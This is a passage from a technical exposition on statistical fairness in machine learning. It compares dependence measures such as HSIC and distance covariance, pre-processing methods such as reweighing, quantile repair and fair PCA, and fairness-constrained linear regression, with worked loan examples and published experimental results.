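I(f; A) = E[log( p(f, A) / (p(f) p(A)) )].

For yes-or-no decisions, the mutual information between decision and group depends only on the selection rates and group sizes. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 30% of another of the same size, the decision carries 0.067 bits of information about group, out of a possible 1. For a continuous score, the designer has to estimate probability densities, which change whenever training updates the model.

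Maximal correlation, also called Rényi correlation, is the highest correlation that any function of the score can have with any function of the attribute. It is 1 for the insurer, because the score correlates perfectly with the square of rescaled age. With two groups, finding it amounts to predicting group membership from the score as well as possible.

That search must be repeated whenever the score changes. Aswani and Olfat point out that mutual information and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance are also solutions to optimisation problems. Using any of these measures as a constraint places one optimisation problem inside another, which makes training very difficult. Moment conditions avoid this because a designer can calculate them directly from the sample.

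The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also has a direct formula. It uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two values are. With two groups and the kernel AA′ for the attribute, it equals

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² × (S₁₁ + S₀₀ − 2S₁₀),

where S₁₁ and S₀₀ are the average similarities between two scores from the same group, and S₁₀ is the average similarity between scores from different groups.

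The kernel determines which differences HSIC measures. If the similarity of two scores f and f′ is their product, the bracket is the squared difference in means, so HSIC is zero under mean parity. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) calls this version "fairness in expectation". With the kernel (1 + ff′)², the bracket is twice the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in second moments, so HSIC is zero under mean-and-variance parity. Kernels such as the Gaussian, exp(−(f − f′)²/2σ²), involve every power of the score. If the kernels for both variables are of this kind, HSIC is zero only under independence, as *FairSplit* (2026) notes.

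A designer who reports an HSIC of zero needs to name the kernel. In *Fair Kernel Learning* (2017), the HSIC used for linear regression is zero whenever the predictions and the attribute are uncorrelated. Petrulionyte and colleagues point out that the paper's nonlinear version still uses a linear kernel for the predictions. This version can detect a curved relationship between the attribute and the average prediction, but not a difference in the variance of the predictions.

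With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC also depends on the kernel's width σ. Suppose groups P and Q both have a mean score of 55, with standard deviations of 10 and 15. HSIC is 0.002 when σ is 10, but less than a billionth when σ is 1,000, because the kernel then gives nearly the same value for every pair of scores. *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting* (2023) warns that HSIC depends on the scale of the data and recommends normalising it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a version that always lies between 0 and 1.

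Distance covariance replaces similarities with distances between pairs of people, so there is no width to choose. *Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) describes its square as HSIC with kernels derived from distances. For two groups, it has a simple interpretation:

dCov² = 4p²(1 − p)² × ∫ (gap in pass rates at cut-off t)² dt.

Because it adds up squared gaps, distance covariance gives more weight to large gaps than the Wasserstein distance does.

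HSIC and distance covariance are easier to use in training than mutual information or maximal correlation, but the standard calculation compares every pair of people. For 10,000 people, each table of similarities has 100 million entries. Designers can reduce the work by calculating the measure on small batches, but the estimates are noisier.

### When a prediction shrinks towards a constant

The measures also differ on whether a model approaches independence as its predictions become more alike. In an example from Aswani and Olfat, A is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the prediction is f = B × A. As B approaches zero, everyone's prediction does too.

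| Measure | B = 1 | B = 0.1 | B = 0.001 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of f and A | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Squared distance covariance | 0.178 | 0.018 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, joint against product | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maximal correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |

The last three measures don't change until B is exactly zero, because until then anyone who sees the prediction can work out A. In Aswani and Olfat's theory, a model should count as nearly independent when its predictions are nearly constant, so they conclude that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and mutual information are unsuitable and use characteristic functions instead.

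Whether this is the right choice depends on how people use the predictions. If f is a dose of morphine, reducing B makes patients' treatment more equal, and a measure should reflect that. If f is a score that a lender compares with a cut-off of zero, the same people pass at B = 0.001 as at B = 1. A lender could therefore meet any positive tolerance on the moments by dividing every score and cut-off by a large enough number, without changing any decisions. An auditor can prevent this by rescaling the scores to a fixed standard deviation before measuring their dependence on the attribute.

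## Changing the training data before a model is fitted

Designers can also try to remove dependence on the sensitive attribute from the training data, then fit any ordinary model to the altered data. Researchers call this pre-processing. Some methods change the labels (the recorded responses) or the weight of each record, while others change the features.

### Changing and reweighting the labels

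Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed relabelling some of the training records. In the group with the lower base rate, they change some negative labels to positive. In the other group, they change the same number of positive labels to negative, so the total number of positive labels stays the same. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ records, n in total, and their base rates differ by D, the number of changes needed in each group is

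M = D × n₁ × n₂ / n.

If the loan example describes a lender's records of 100 past borrowers from each group, and 60 in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2 repaid, then M is 0.30 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15. The lender relabels 15 defaulters in Group 2 as having repaid and 15 borrowers in Group 1 who repaid as having defaulted. Both groups then have 45 recorded repayments.

Kamiran and Calders choose which records to relabel by training a model on the original data and using it to rank people. They relabel the highest-ranked negatives in one group and the lowest-ranked positives in the other, because changing borderline cases should reduce accuracy the least. If the lender's ranking depends only on district, the lender relabels the six Group 2 defaulters in the North before any in the South.

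Relabelling puts false statements into the records. Reweighing, a method that Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy introduced in 2009, leaves every label as it is and gives each record a weight that depends on its group and label:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were independent. The denominator is the actual share. For repayers in Group 1, the weight is 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.75.

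| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Group 2, repaid | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Group 2, defaulted | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

The weighted repayment rate is 45% in both groups. Some learning algorithms can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also describe a version that resamples the records, drawing 45 repayers and 55 defaulters from Group 1 and the same proportions from Group 2. In a variant called preferential sampling, they duplicate or drop borderline records first.

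### Why independent labels do not guarantee independent predictions

The features a model predicts from still differ between groups after the labels have changed. Suppose the lender trains a model that uses only the borrower's district. On the original records, the North scores 0.7 and the South 0.2. The scores become 0.63 and 0.27 after reweighing, or 0.65 and 0.25 after relabelling. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2 in all three cases. The gap between the groups' average scores shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21 with reweighing and 0.24 with relabelling.

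Letting the model also use A doesn't solve the problem. On the relabelled data, such a model gives Group 1 scores of 0.56 in the North and 0 in the South, and Group 2 scores of 1 in the North and 0.31 in the South. The average is now 0.45 in both groups, which satisfies mean parity, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the lender again approves 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2.

Reweighing has no effect if the features predict repayment perfectly. Every record then fits the same rule regardless of its weight, and a model that learns this rule approves 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2.

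Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on US census data covering 48,842 people, in which the share of men with a high income was 19.5 percentage points above the share of women. They altered only the training records and measured results on unaltered ones. When a decision tree was trained on the original data, the share of men it predicted to have a high income was 16.5 points above the share of women, and leaving out sex did not reduce this gap. Preferential sampling reduced it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Always predicting a low income would have been right 76.3% of the time, so the tree lost less than a fifth of its advantage over that rule.

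The results also depended on the model. For a model that classifies each person by the seven most similar records, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.9 points to 0.1. Kamiran and Calders then varied the number of similar records from 1 to 19 after relabelling, and found that using more of them increased both accuracy and the gap. Averaging over more records smooths away some of the label changes, so the model follows them less closely.

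Overall, relabelling and preferential sampling gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than reweighing. All these methods are easy to apply, but a designer has to measure the finished model's selection rates to know whether a method worked.

### A guarantee for every model

Changing the features can guarantee that a model satisfies independence, which changing the labels can't do. If the full set of transformed features, W, is jointly independent of A, every combination of feature values is equally common in all groups. Any model that uses only W then satisfies independence.

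To prove this, take any model h and any number z, and let S be the set of feature combinations to which h gives a score of at least z. Then

Pr(h(W) ≥ z | A = a) = Pr(W ∈ S | A = a) = Pr(W ∈ S).

The second equality holds because W is independent of A. Therefore, for every z, the share of people who score at least z is the same in every group, which is the definition of independence for scores.

The proof holds for any learning algorithm and any response, including labels that depend strongly on A, so one transformed data set can be used to train many models. But the guarantee fails if the model also receives A, or if it scores people whose features were not transformed in the same way.

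If the features are only approximately independent of A, an auditor can check how well they predict group membership. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, connected this check to the four-fifths rule. Suppose a model selects a share s of the disadvantaged group and just fails the rule, so it selects 1.25s of the other group. Anyone could then guess people's groups from the model's decisions by assuming that everyone selected belongs to the advantaged group. This guess is wrong for a share s of the disadvantaged group and 1 − 1.25s of the other, so the average of the two error rates is

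(s + 1 − 1.25s) / 2 = 1/2 − s/8.

The more a model violates the rule, the easier it is to guess group membership. So if every method of guessing group membership from the features has an average error above 1/2 − s/8, every model that uses those features and selects a share s of the disadvantaged group satisfies the rule.

The threshold is an average error of 45% for s = 40% and 49.5% for s = 4%. In a small sample, an error of 49.5% is hard to tell apart from random guessing. An auditor also cannot try every method of guessing, and a better one might succeed where the ones tried fail.

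### Repairing one feature at a time

Feldman and colleagues also proposed a way to transform numerical features, now often called quantile repair. It replaces each person's value with one that depends only on the person's rank within their own group. With two groups, the new value is halfway between the values that the two groups have at that rank:

x̃ = ½ [F₁⁻¹(u) + F₂⁻¹(u)].

Here u is the share of the person's own group with a value of at most x, and F₁⁻¹(u) and F₂⁻¹(u) are the values at that rank in groups 1 and 2. With more than two groups, the method uses the median of the groups' values at each rank.

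In Feldman and colleagues' invented example, women's test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get a repaired score of 625. After the repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, and everyone keeps the same rank within their own group.

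A designer who wants to keep more of the original information can move each value only part of the way, using a setting λ between 0 and 1:

new value = (1 − λ)x + λx̃.

At λ = 0.5, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5. The Wasserstein distance between the groups falls in proportion to λ, so here it halves.

Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness by averaging a model's accuracy on people with positive responses and its accuracy on people with negative ones. On the US income data, full repair with respect to sex reduced this average from about 74% to 72%. On data about 1,000 German borrowers, full repair with respect to age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Repairing the income data for sex and race together lowered the average about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs, probably in part because the data set was large enough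 to contain many people in each combined group.

Quantile repair makes each feature independent of A, but a model can still predict A from the features together. For example, two features might each be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, but have a correlation of 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair leaves the features and their correlations unchanged.

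Now suppose the score is the sum of the two features. Its variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. With a cut-off of 2, the pass rate is 14.6% in the first group and 0.08% in the second. Quantile repair can't remove this kind of difference because it preserves ranks within each group, and therefore how the features vary together.

### Repairing features in sequence

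Johndrow and Lum solved this problem by transforming the features in sequence and taking account of the earlier ones at each step:

W₁ = G₁⁻¹(F(X₁ | A))

W₂ = G₂⁻¹(F(X₂ | A, W₁))

W₃ = G₃⁻¹(F(X₃ | A, W₁, W₂)), and so on.

F(X₂ | A, W₁) is a person's rank on the second feature among people with the same A and W₁. G₂⁻¹ turns that rank into a value from a common distribution, usually the feature's distribution in the whole population.

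For a continuous feature, ranks within any set of comparable people are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each new feature therefore has the same distribution whatever the values of A and the earlier new features. Writing p for a probability density, we get

p(w₁, w₂, w₃ | a) = p(w₁ | a) × p(w₂ | a, w₁) × p(w₃ | a, w₁, w₂) = p(w₁) × p(w₂) × p(w₃).

The right side does not contain a, so the new features are jointly independent of A, and the guarantee for every model applies.

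In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the first feature stays as it is. The second becomes (X₂ − 0.8X₁)/0.6 in one group and (X₂ + 0.8X₁)/0.6 in the other. The sum of the new features has a variance of 2 in both groups, and 7.9% of each group passes the cut-off of 2.

The new features are also independent of one another, which makes them harder to interpret. If age is adjusted first and number of prior arrests second, the second new feature measures how many prior arrests a person has compared with people of the same race and adjusted age. A judge would find a simple race-adjusted count easier to understand, but adjusting each feature separately gives up the guarantee. When Johndrow and Lum simulated 10,000 people with two features, adjusting the features separately left a visible difference between the groups' predictions, while adjusting them in sequence almost eliminated it.

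### Yes-or-no features and chance

*An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), the preprint of Johndrow and Lum's paper, points out that quantile repair can't remove a yes-or-no feature's association with the group, because it gives everyone with a yes one new value and everyone with a no another. Their own algorithm handles such features by adding randomness.

In the loan example, 80 people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2 live in the North. To give both groups the same share of Northerners, the algorithm recodes three eighths of Group 1's Northerners, picked at random, as Southerners, and three eighths of Group 2's Southerners as Northerners. Each group now has 50 recorded Northerners. Of these 100 people, 55 would repay, compared with 35 of the 100 recorded Southerners. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 therefore approves the recorded Northerners, who make up half of each group.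 If it had lent to the 100 people who really live in the North, it could have expected 70 repayments instead of 55.

Under this procedure, two people with identical records can get different decisions by luck. Johndrow and Lum therefore create 50 randomised versions of the data and average each person's predictions. This reduces the role of luck but weakens the guarantee, because the average prediction again reflects where a person really lives. With many versions, the averages in the loan example approach these values:

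| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the North | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| Lives in the South | 0.35 | 0.425 |

Both groups have a mean prediction of 0.45, so mean parity holds. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.45 would approve 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. The averaged predictions therefore violate independence, even though each randomised data set satisfies it.

### Predicting re-arrest without information about race

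The problem was small in Johndrow and Lum's application, where the distributions of predicted risk were nearly identical across races. They used records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The features were age, sex, the number of adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges, and the response was re-arrest within two years. Johndrow and Lum trained one random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the original features without race and another on the adjusted features. They called people high-risk if their predicted probability of re-arrest was above 0.5.

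| | African American: before, after | Caucasian: before, after | Hispanic: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share called high-risk | 47%, 40% | 25%, 39% | 27%, 42% |
| Accuracy | 67%, 66% | 69%, 65% | 72%, 70% |
| High-risk share of those not re-arrested | 28%, 23% | 14%, 28% | 15%, 28% |
| Re-arrested share of those called high-risk | 71%, 73% | 64%, 54% | 65%, 58% |

The adjustment reduced the gap between African American and Caucasian defendants from 22 percentage points to 1. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. COMPAS, which also uses a long psychological questionnaire, had an AUC of 0.70 on these data.

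Overall accuracy changed little, but the distribution of errors across races changed a lot. Among Caucasian defendants who were not re-arrested, the share called high-risk doubled. Some of these apparent errors may be correct predictions if arrest records understate reoffending in this group, as Johndrow and Lum's premise about policing implies. The adjustment brought false positive rates closer together across races, but the share of people called high-risk who were re-arrested now differs more across races, as expected from the conflict between independence and sufficiency.

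The guarantee depends on how well the analyst estimates the distribution of each feature given race and the earlier features. Johndrow and Lum fitted a separate statistical model for almost every feature and checked each by hand, and they advise against automating this. This work would be much harder with hundreds of features. Their checks of the adjusted data covered pairs of variables, so they could have missed dependence that appears only when three or more variables are combined.

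Transforming the features also requires knowing each new defendant's race. Johndrow and Lum propose that the agency that administers the tool should transform them, while the developers see only the adjusted data. If the developers can't infer anyone's race, they can't deliberately target a racial group.

Analysts can also adjust only some of the features. Johndrow and Lum suggest adjusting features that a biased process may have produced, such as prior arrests, and leaving objective ones, such as age, unchanged. Predictions may then still depend on race if age is correlated with it.

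### Removing only the linear association

Estimating whole distributions is unnecessary if the designer will use a linear model and wants only mean parity. The designer can subtract from each feature the part that A predicts linearly:

X̃ = X − [Cov(X, A) / Var(A)] × (A − E[A]).

The covariance of X̃ and A is Cov(X, A) − Cov(X, A) = 0. A linear score is a weighted sum of such features plus a constant, so its covariance with A is also zero. With two groups, zero covariance is the same as mean parity, and the subtraction moves each group's average to the overall average.

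In the loan example, let the feature be 1 for the North and 0 for the South. The adjustment subtracts 0.3 from every value in Group 1 and adds 0.3 to every value in Group 2. A linear regression on the adjusted feature gives the lender's shifted district scores. These scores satisfy mean-and-variance parity, but the approval rates remain at 80% and 20%.

A nonlinear model can undo even mean parity. The new feature equals 0.7 or −0.3 in Group 1 and 1.3 or 0.3 in Group 2, so a decision tree that splits at 0.5 recovers the original districts and their original scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The adjustment can also make it easier for nonlinear models to infer a person's group. Here, the new feature identifies everyone's group exactly, whereas guessing from the district alone was right only 80% of the time.

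### Fair principal component analysis

Subtraction requires knowing everyone's value of A when the model is in use. A designer can avoid this by using the same formula for everyone and keeping only combinations of features that have the same average in every group. Suppose one group's average is higher than the other's by 3 on feature X₁ and by 4 on feature X₂. The combination 4X₁ − 3X₂ then has the same average in both groups, because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0.

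Fair principal component analysis extends this idea to many features. Ordinary principal component analysis replaces a large set of features with a smaller number of weighted sums, chosen to reproduce the original data as closely as possible. In *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, Olfat and Aswani (2018) sought a version from which nobody could infer the sensitive attribute. They limited the differences between the groups' means and covariances in the reduced data, using semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. They also used the method to cluster health data without regard to age, as an insurer might before setting rates.

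Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, found a much faster method for matching the means alone. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average feature vectors and the columns of U hold the weights of the new features, the means match when

Uᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0.

Every column of U must be perpendicular to the difference between the group averages. The algorithm removes that direction from the data and runs ordinary PCA on the rest. With m groups, it removes up to m − 1 directions. On simulated data with 100 features, Olfat and Aswani's method took more than 2,000 seconds, while Kleindessner and colleagues' algorithms took less than half a second even with 800 features.

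Equal means guarantee full independence if the features are normally distributed with the same covariances in both groups. Otherwise the variances of the new features can still differ, and a designer may want to match the covariances too:

Uᵀ(Σ₁ − Σ₀)U = 0,

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the groups' covariance matrices. This condition can be impossible to satisfy. If every feature varies more in one group and the features are uncorrelated, every weighted sum of them also varies more in that group. Kleindessner and colleagues therefore look for an approximate solution, restricting the data to the directions in which the groups' variances differ least before applying PCA.

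To test both versions on the US income data, they reduced its 97 features to 10 and trained a linear support vector machine, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, and a neural network on the result. The gaps in the table are differences in selection rates between the groups, in percentage points.

| Features | Linear model: accuracy, gap | Curved boundaries: accuracy, gap | Neural network: accuracy, gap |
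|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 82.7%, 18 | 93.6%, 16 | 89.1%, 20 |
| Equal means | 81.3%, 4 | 93.4%, 16 | 88.2%, 16 |
| Equal means, similar covariances | 75.1%, 0 | 86.9%, 9 | 82.9%, 7 |

Making the means equal removed most of the linear model's gap with little loss of accuracy, but it did not reduce the gap for the model with curved boundaries. Making the covariances similar roughly halved that model's gap but lowered its accuracy by nearly seven percentage points. The linear model's perfect parity in the last row is worthless, because its 75.1% accuracy is the same as that of predicting a low income for everybody.

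Kleindessner and colleagues also tested a method by Lee and others for matching the whole distributions of the reduced features. Its stricter setting reduced the gap for the model with curved boundaries to 5 points and that model's accuracy to 83.6%.

For designers who want only partial independence, Kleindessner and colleagues suggest multiplying the ordinary PCA features by a small number and adding them back. A model whose weights must stay small can then make little use of them. This works only for models with such a limit, because anyone can undo the multiplication and recover all the information about the group.

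The name "fair PCA" has a second, unrelated meaning. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) adjusts the weight of each group's covariance matrix to keep the reduced data from reproducing one group's records much less accurately than another's. Data that meet this goal can still reveal everyone's group.

### Moving all the features together

Recent work treats each person's features as one point and moves whole groups of points towards a common distribution. The target is usually the Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of distributions. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the groups' feature distributions, with weights λ₁ and λ₂ that add up to 1, it is the distribution P that minimises

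λ₁ W₂(P, Q₁)² + λ₂ W₂(P, Q₂)².

W₂² is the smallest average squared distance that people's features must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single feature and two equally weighted groups, the barycenter is the distribution that quantile repair produces. With several features, the barycenter also depends on how they vary together. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the barycenter has uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 0.8. The sum of the two features then exceeds 2 for 5.7% of each group.

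Gordaliza and colleagues proposed this "total repair" in 2019. Since both groups end up with the same joint distribution, the guarantee holds for every model. But in practice the calculation pairs up the people in a particular sample, so it doesn't determine how to repair a new person's data. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends the repair to new people with a smooth interpolation, which avoids solving the whole problem again each time.

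Computing a barycenter is also slow when there are many records. Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, start from random points and move them step by step towards the barycenter, using a small random sample from each group at every step. Their algorithm ran between 2 and 50 times faster than earlier methods that process all the records at once. It can also include labels in the distance, so that moving a point towards records with a different label costs more:

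distance² = ‖x − x′‖² + β‖y − y′‖².

A larger β gives more weight to differences in labels. This helps keep people with positive and negative responses apart in the new data, making it more useful for training. But the method generates artificial records instead of transforming real people's features. A model trained on those records isn't guaranteed to satisfy independence when a lender applies it to real applicants, unless the lender can also move the applicants' features to the same distribution.

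*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares several methods of computing barycenters by training a logistic regression on the data each one repaired. Most of the methods improved the ratio of the groups' selection rates. Those that use the sampled records directly tended to achieve more parity but lose accuracy, while neural-network methods tended to preserve accuracy but leave some of the gap between groups. Matching many features at once is difficult, and an organisation that needs only one score can adjust the finished score instead of the training data.

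## Linear regression with limits on group differences

A designer can also leave the data unchanged and restrict the model during training. Linear regression is the simplest case, because the most accurate linear model with equal average predictions across groups has an exact formula.

### Least squares with equal means

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression*, were the first to study linear regression under constraints of this kind. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients b that minimise the squared error ‖y − Xb‖², where X has one row of features per person and y lists the responses. If d is the difference between two groups' average features, the gap between their average predictions is dᵀb. The task is therefore to

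minimise ‖y − Xb‖² subject to dᵀb = 0.

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constraint into an extra term, 2λdᵀb, in the quantity to be minimised. Setting the derivative to zero gives

XᵀXb = Xᵀy − λd, so b = b* − λ(XᵀX)⁻¹d,

where b* is the ordinary least-squares solution. Since dᵀb must be zero,

λ = dᵀb* / [dᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹d].

The numerator is the gap that ordinary regression leaves, so the correction is zero when there is no gap. The vector (XᵀX)⁻¹d holds the coefficients of a regression that predicts group membership from the features, with membership coded as 1/n₁ for the n₁ people in one group and −1/n₂ for the n₂ people in the other. The constrained model therefore subtracts a multiple of the best linear prediction of a person's group membership from that person's ordinary prediction.

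If A is one of the features, that guess is always right, and all scores in a group shift by the same amount. In the loan example, ordinary regression on district and group gives a score of 0.7 in the North and 0.2 in the South, regardless of group. Adding the constraint gives the lender's shifted district scores, so these are the most accurate linear scores with equal means. The constraint raises the average squared error from 0.185 to 0.2075.

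If the lender can't use A, district is the only feature left. Its average differs between the groups, so mean parity requires its coefficient to be zero, and everyone gets a score of 0.45. The error is then 0.2475. Mean parity raises the error nearly three times as much as it did when the lender could use A.

Calders and colleagues also derived models with a constraint on the residuals, the differences between responses and predictions. Requiring the average residual to be the same in both groups replaces dᵀb = 0 with dᵀb = ȳ₁ − ȳ₂, the gap in average responses. The same derivation works, but this constraint preserves the recorded gap and prevents the model's predictions from making it larger or smaller. The lender's original district scores already satisfy it, because their group averages, 0.6 and 0.3, equal the base rates.

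### Comparing only similar people

Part of a gap may have a cause that the designer considers legitimate. To allow for this, Calders and colleagues use propensity scores, a tool from causal inference. They use the characteristics that may justify a difference to estimate each person's probability of belonging to one of the groups. They then sort people with similar probabilities into strata and control the gap within each stratum.

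Suppose the lender regards district as a legitimate characteristic. An applicant from the North has an 80% chance of belonging to Group 1, and one from the South a 20% chance, so each district forms a stratum. The two groups already have the same score within each district, so the method changes nothing and the overall gap of 0.30 remains. If the lender had scored Northerners in Group 1 at 0.75 and those in Group 2 at 0.65, the method would have removed that difference.

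The method needs members of both groups in every stratum. If the characteristics predict group membership almost perfectly, nearly everyone in each stratum belongs to one group, leaving too few members of the other for a comparison.

### Features that may justify a difference

*Impartial Predictive Modeling* (Johnson, Foster and Stine, 2016) argues that a designer must sort the features before deciding what to remove. Legitimate features, such as credit history, may justify different average predictions. Suspect features, such as an applicant's address, carry useful information but may differ between groups because of discrimination. The same feature can belong to either category. Education might be legitimate in Finland, where schools are fairly equal, and suspect in the United States, where they are not. The designer has to choose the category on social and moral grounds, because it can't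 be determined from the regression.

The paper's example of 1,000 borrowers in two groups shows what each choice implies. In Group L, 18% have a high level of education, compared with 67% in Group M. The table gives the predicted risk of default.

| Method | Low education: L, M | High education: L, M | Gap in average risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on education and group | 50%, 40% | 20%, 10% | 25 |
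| Regression on education alone | 47.5%, 47.5% | 12.5%, 12.5% | 17 |
| Education treated as legitimate | 45.5%, 45.5% | 15.5%, 15.5% | 15 |
| Education treated as suspect | 39%, 53.5% | 9%, 23.5% | 0 |

The first row matches the recorded default rates. In the second row, education is partly a proxy for the omitted group variable. Its apparent effect grows from 30 to 35 percentage points, which hurts Group L because most of its members have little education.

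For a legitimate feature, Johnson and colleagues therefore fit the regression with A and then drop A's term when making predictions. The coefficient on education reflects only education's own effect of 30 points and includes none of the group's effect. A bank needs to know A to train this model but not to score new applicants.

For a suspect feature, Johnson and colleagues also subtract the part that A predicts, so the model uses only how far a person's education departs from the group's average. This gives the same predictions as the equal-means regression with A among its features. Among people with little education, members of Group M default less often than members of the other group, 40% against 50%, but now have the higher predicted risk. They concede that this looks like discrimination against Group M unless one accepts that unequal opportunities caused the difference in education.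 Universities make a similar assumption when they compare applicants' test scores with the average for their region.

Most models contain both kinds of feature. If x is legitimate and w is suspect, the prediction is

b₀ + bₓx + b_w(w − cA),

where the coefficients bₓ and b_w come from a regression that also includes A, and c is the coefficient of A when a second regression predicts w from A and x. Any remaining gap in average predictions then comes from x.

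Johnson and colleagues tested the extremes on about 6,500 wine ratings, with red or white as the sensitive attribute. White wines scored 0.24 points higher than reds on average. To imitate biased records, they raised the ratings of a random 70% of the white wines by one point, which increased the gap to 0.94. They trained models on the altered ratings and measured the error on the original ones.

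| Linear model | Gap in average predictions | Root mean squared error on original ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Propensity strata | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| All features legitimate | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| All features suspect | 0 | 0.91 |

The strata removed little of the gap because red and white wines are chemically easy to tell apart. Removing the whole gap gave the lowest error, although it also erased the 0.24-point gap that existed before the tampering. On the altered ratings, the same model had an error of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for ordinary regression, so an analyst with only the biased records would have concluded that fairness made the predictions worse.

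The approach can also correct a model whose workings are unknown. Johnson and colleagues included the predictions of a random forest as one more suspect feature. When they treated all the features as suspect, the gap fell from 0.93 to zero and the error on the original ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.81.

### A limit on explained variance

A designer who wants to reduce a gap without closing it needs a way to say how much may remain. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, limited the share of the predictions' variance that A explains. They first remove from every feature its linear association with A, as in pre-processing, and call the remainders U. The model is then

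f = αA + βᵀU,

with all variables centred at zero. Since A and U are uncorrelated, the variance of f is the sum of two parts, and the limit is

α²Var(A) / [α²Var(A) + βᵀVβ] ≤ ε,

where V is the covariance matrix of U and ε is the largest share the designer accepts. For one sensitive attribute, this share is the squared correlation between the predictions and A. The same formula, with a vector of coefficients in place of α, covers several attributes at once, including numerical ones such as age.

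For example, two groups of the same size, P and Q, might have mean scores of 60 and 50 and standard deviations of 10 and 15. The average variance within the groups is (100 + 225)/2 = 162.5. Each group's mean is 5 points from the overall mean, which adds 5² = 25, for a total variance of 187.5. Group membership therefore explains 25/187.5, or about 13%, of the variance.

Suppose the designer sets ε at 5% and moves the two groups towards each other. If g is the remaining gap, the variance between groups is g²/4, and

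(g²/4) / (g²/4 + 162.5) = 0.05

gives a gap of about 5.85 points. A limit of 5% sounds strict, but more than half of the original 10-point gap survives, because the explained variance depends on the square of the gap.

### Why the problem is nonconvex, and how to solve it

Standard optimisation methods work best when the permitted models form a convex set, meaning that any average of two permitted models is also permitted. Under the limit on explained variance, the set is not convex. Suppose A and a single remaining feature U both have variance 1, and ε is 20%. The models with α = 1 and β = 2 or β = −2 both just meet the limit, since 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. Their average has α = 1 and β = 0, so A explains all of the variance in its predictions, which exceeds the limit.

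Komiyama and colleagues found an exact solution all the same. They introduce a number c that must be at least as large as the squared error, and minimise c. Up to a constant, this condition is

α²Var(A) + βᵀVβ − 2(αq + βᵀr) ≤ c,

where q and r are the average products of the response with A and with U. The limit on explained variance can be written as

(1 − ε)α²Var(A) − εβᵀVβ ≤ 0.

The minus sign before βᵀVβ makes the problem nonconvex. Dividing the limit by ε and adding it to the first condition cancels that term:

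α²Var(A)/ε − 2(αq + βᵀr) ≤ c.

Komiyama and colleagues replace the limit with this new condition, which is convex. It allows some combinations of α, β and c that violate the original limit, but a theorem from global optimisation shows that each of these is an average of combinations that satisfy that limit. An average of several values of c can't be lower than the lowest of them, so the extra combinations never improve on the best model the original limit allows. Ordinary software can therefore find the optimum.

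### A simpler version with a ridge penalty

As a side effect, the exact solution stretches the differences within each group. The limit applies to a share, so a model can meet it by reducing the effect of A or by exaggerating the effects of everything else. If the scores of P and Q come from ordinary least squares, the most accurate way to meet the 5% limit leaves a gap of 6.06 points and stretches the differences within each group by 3.5%.

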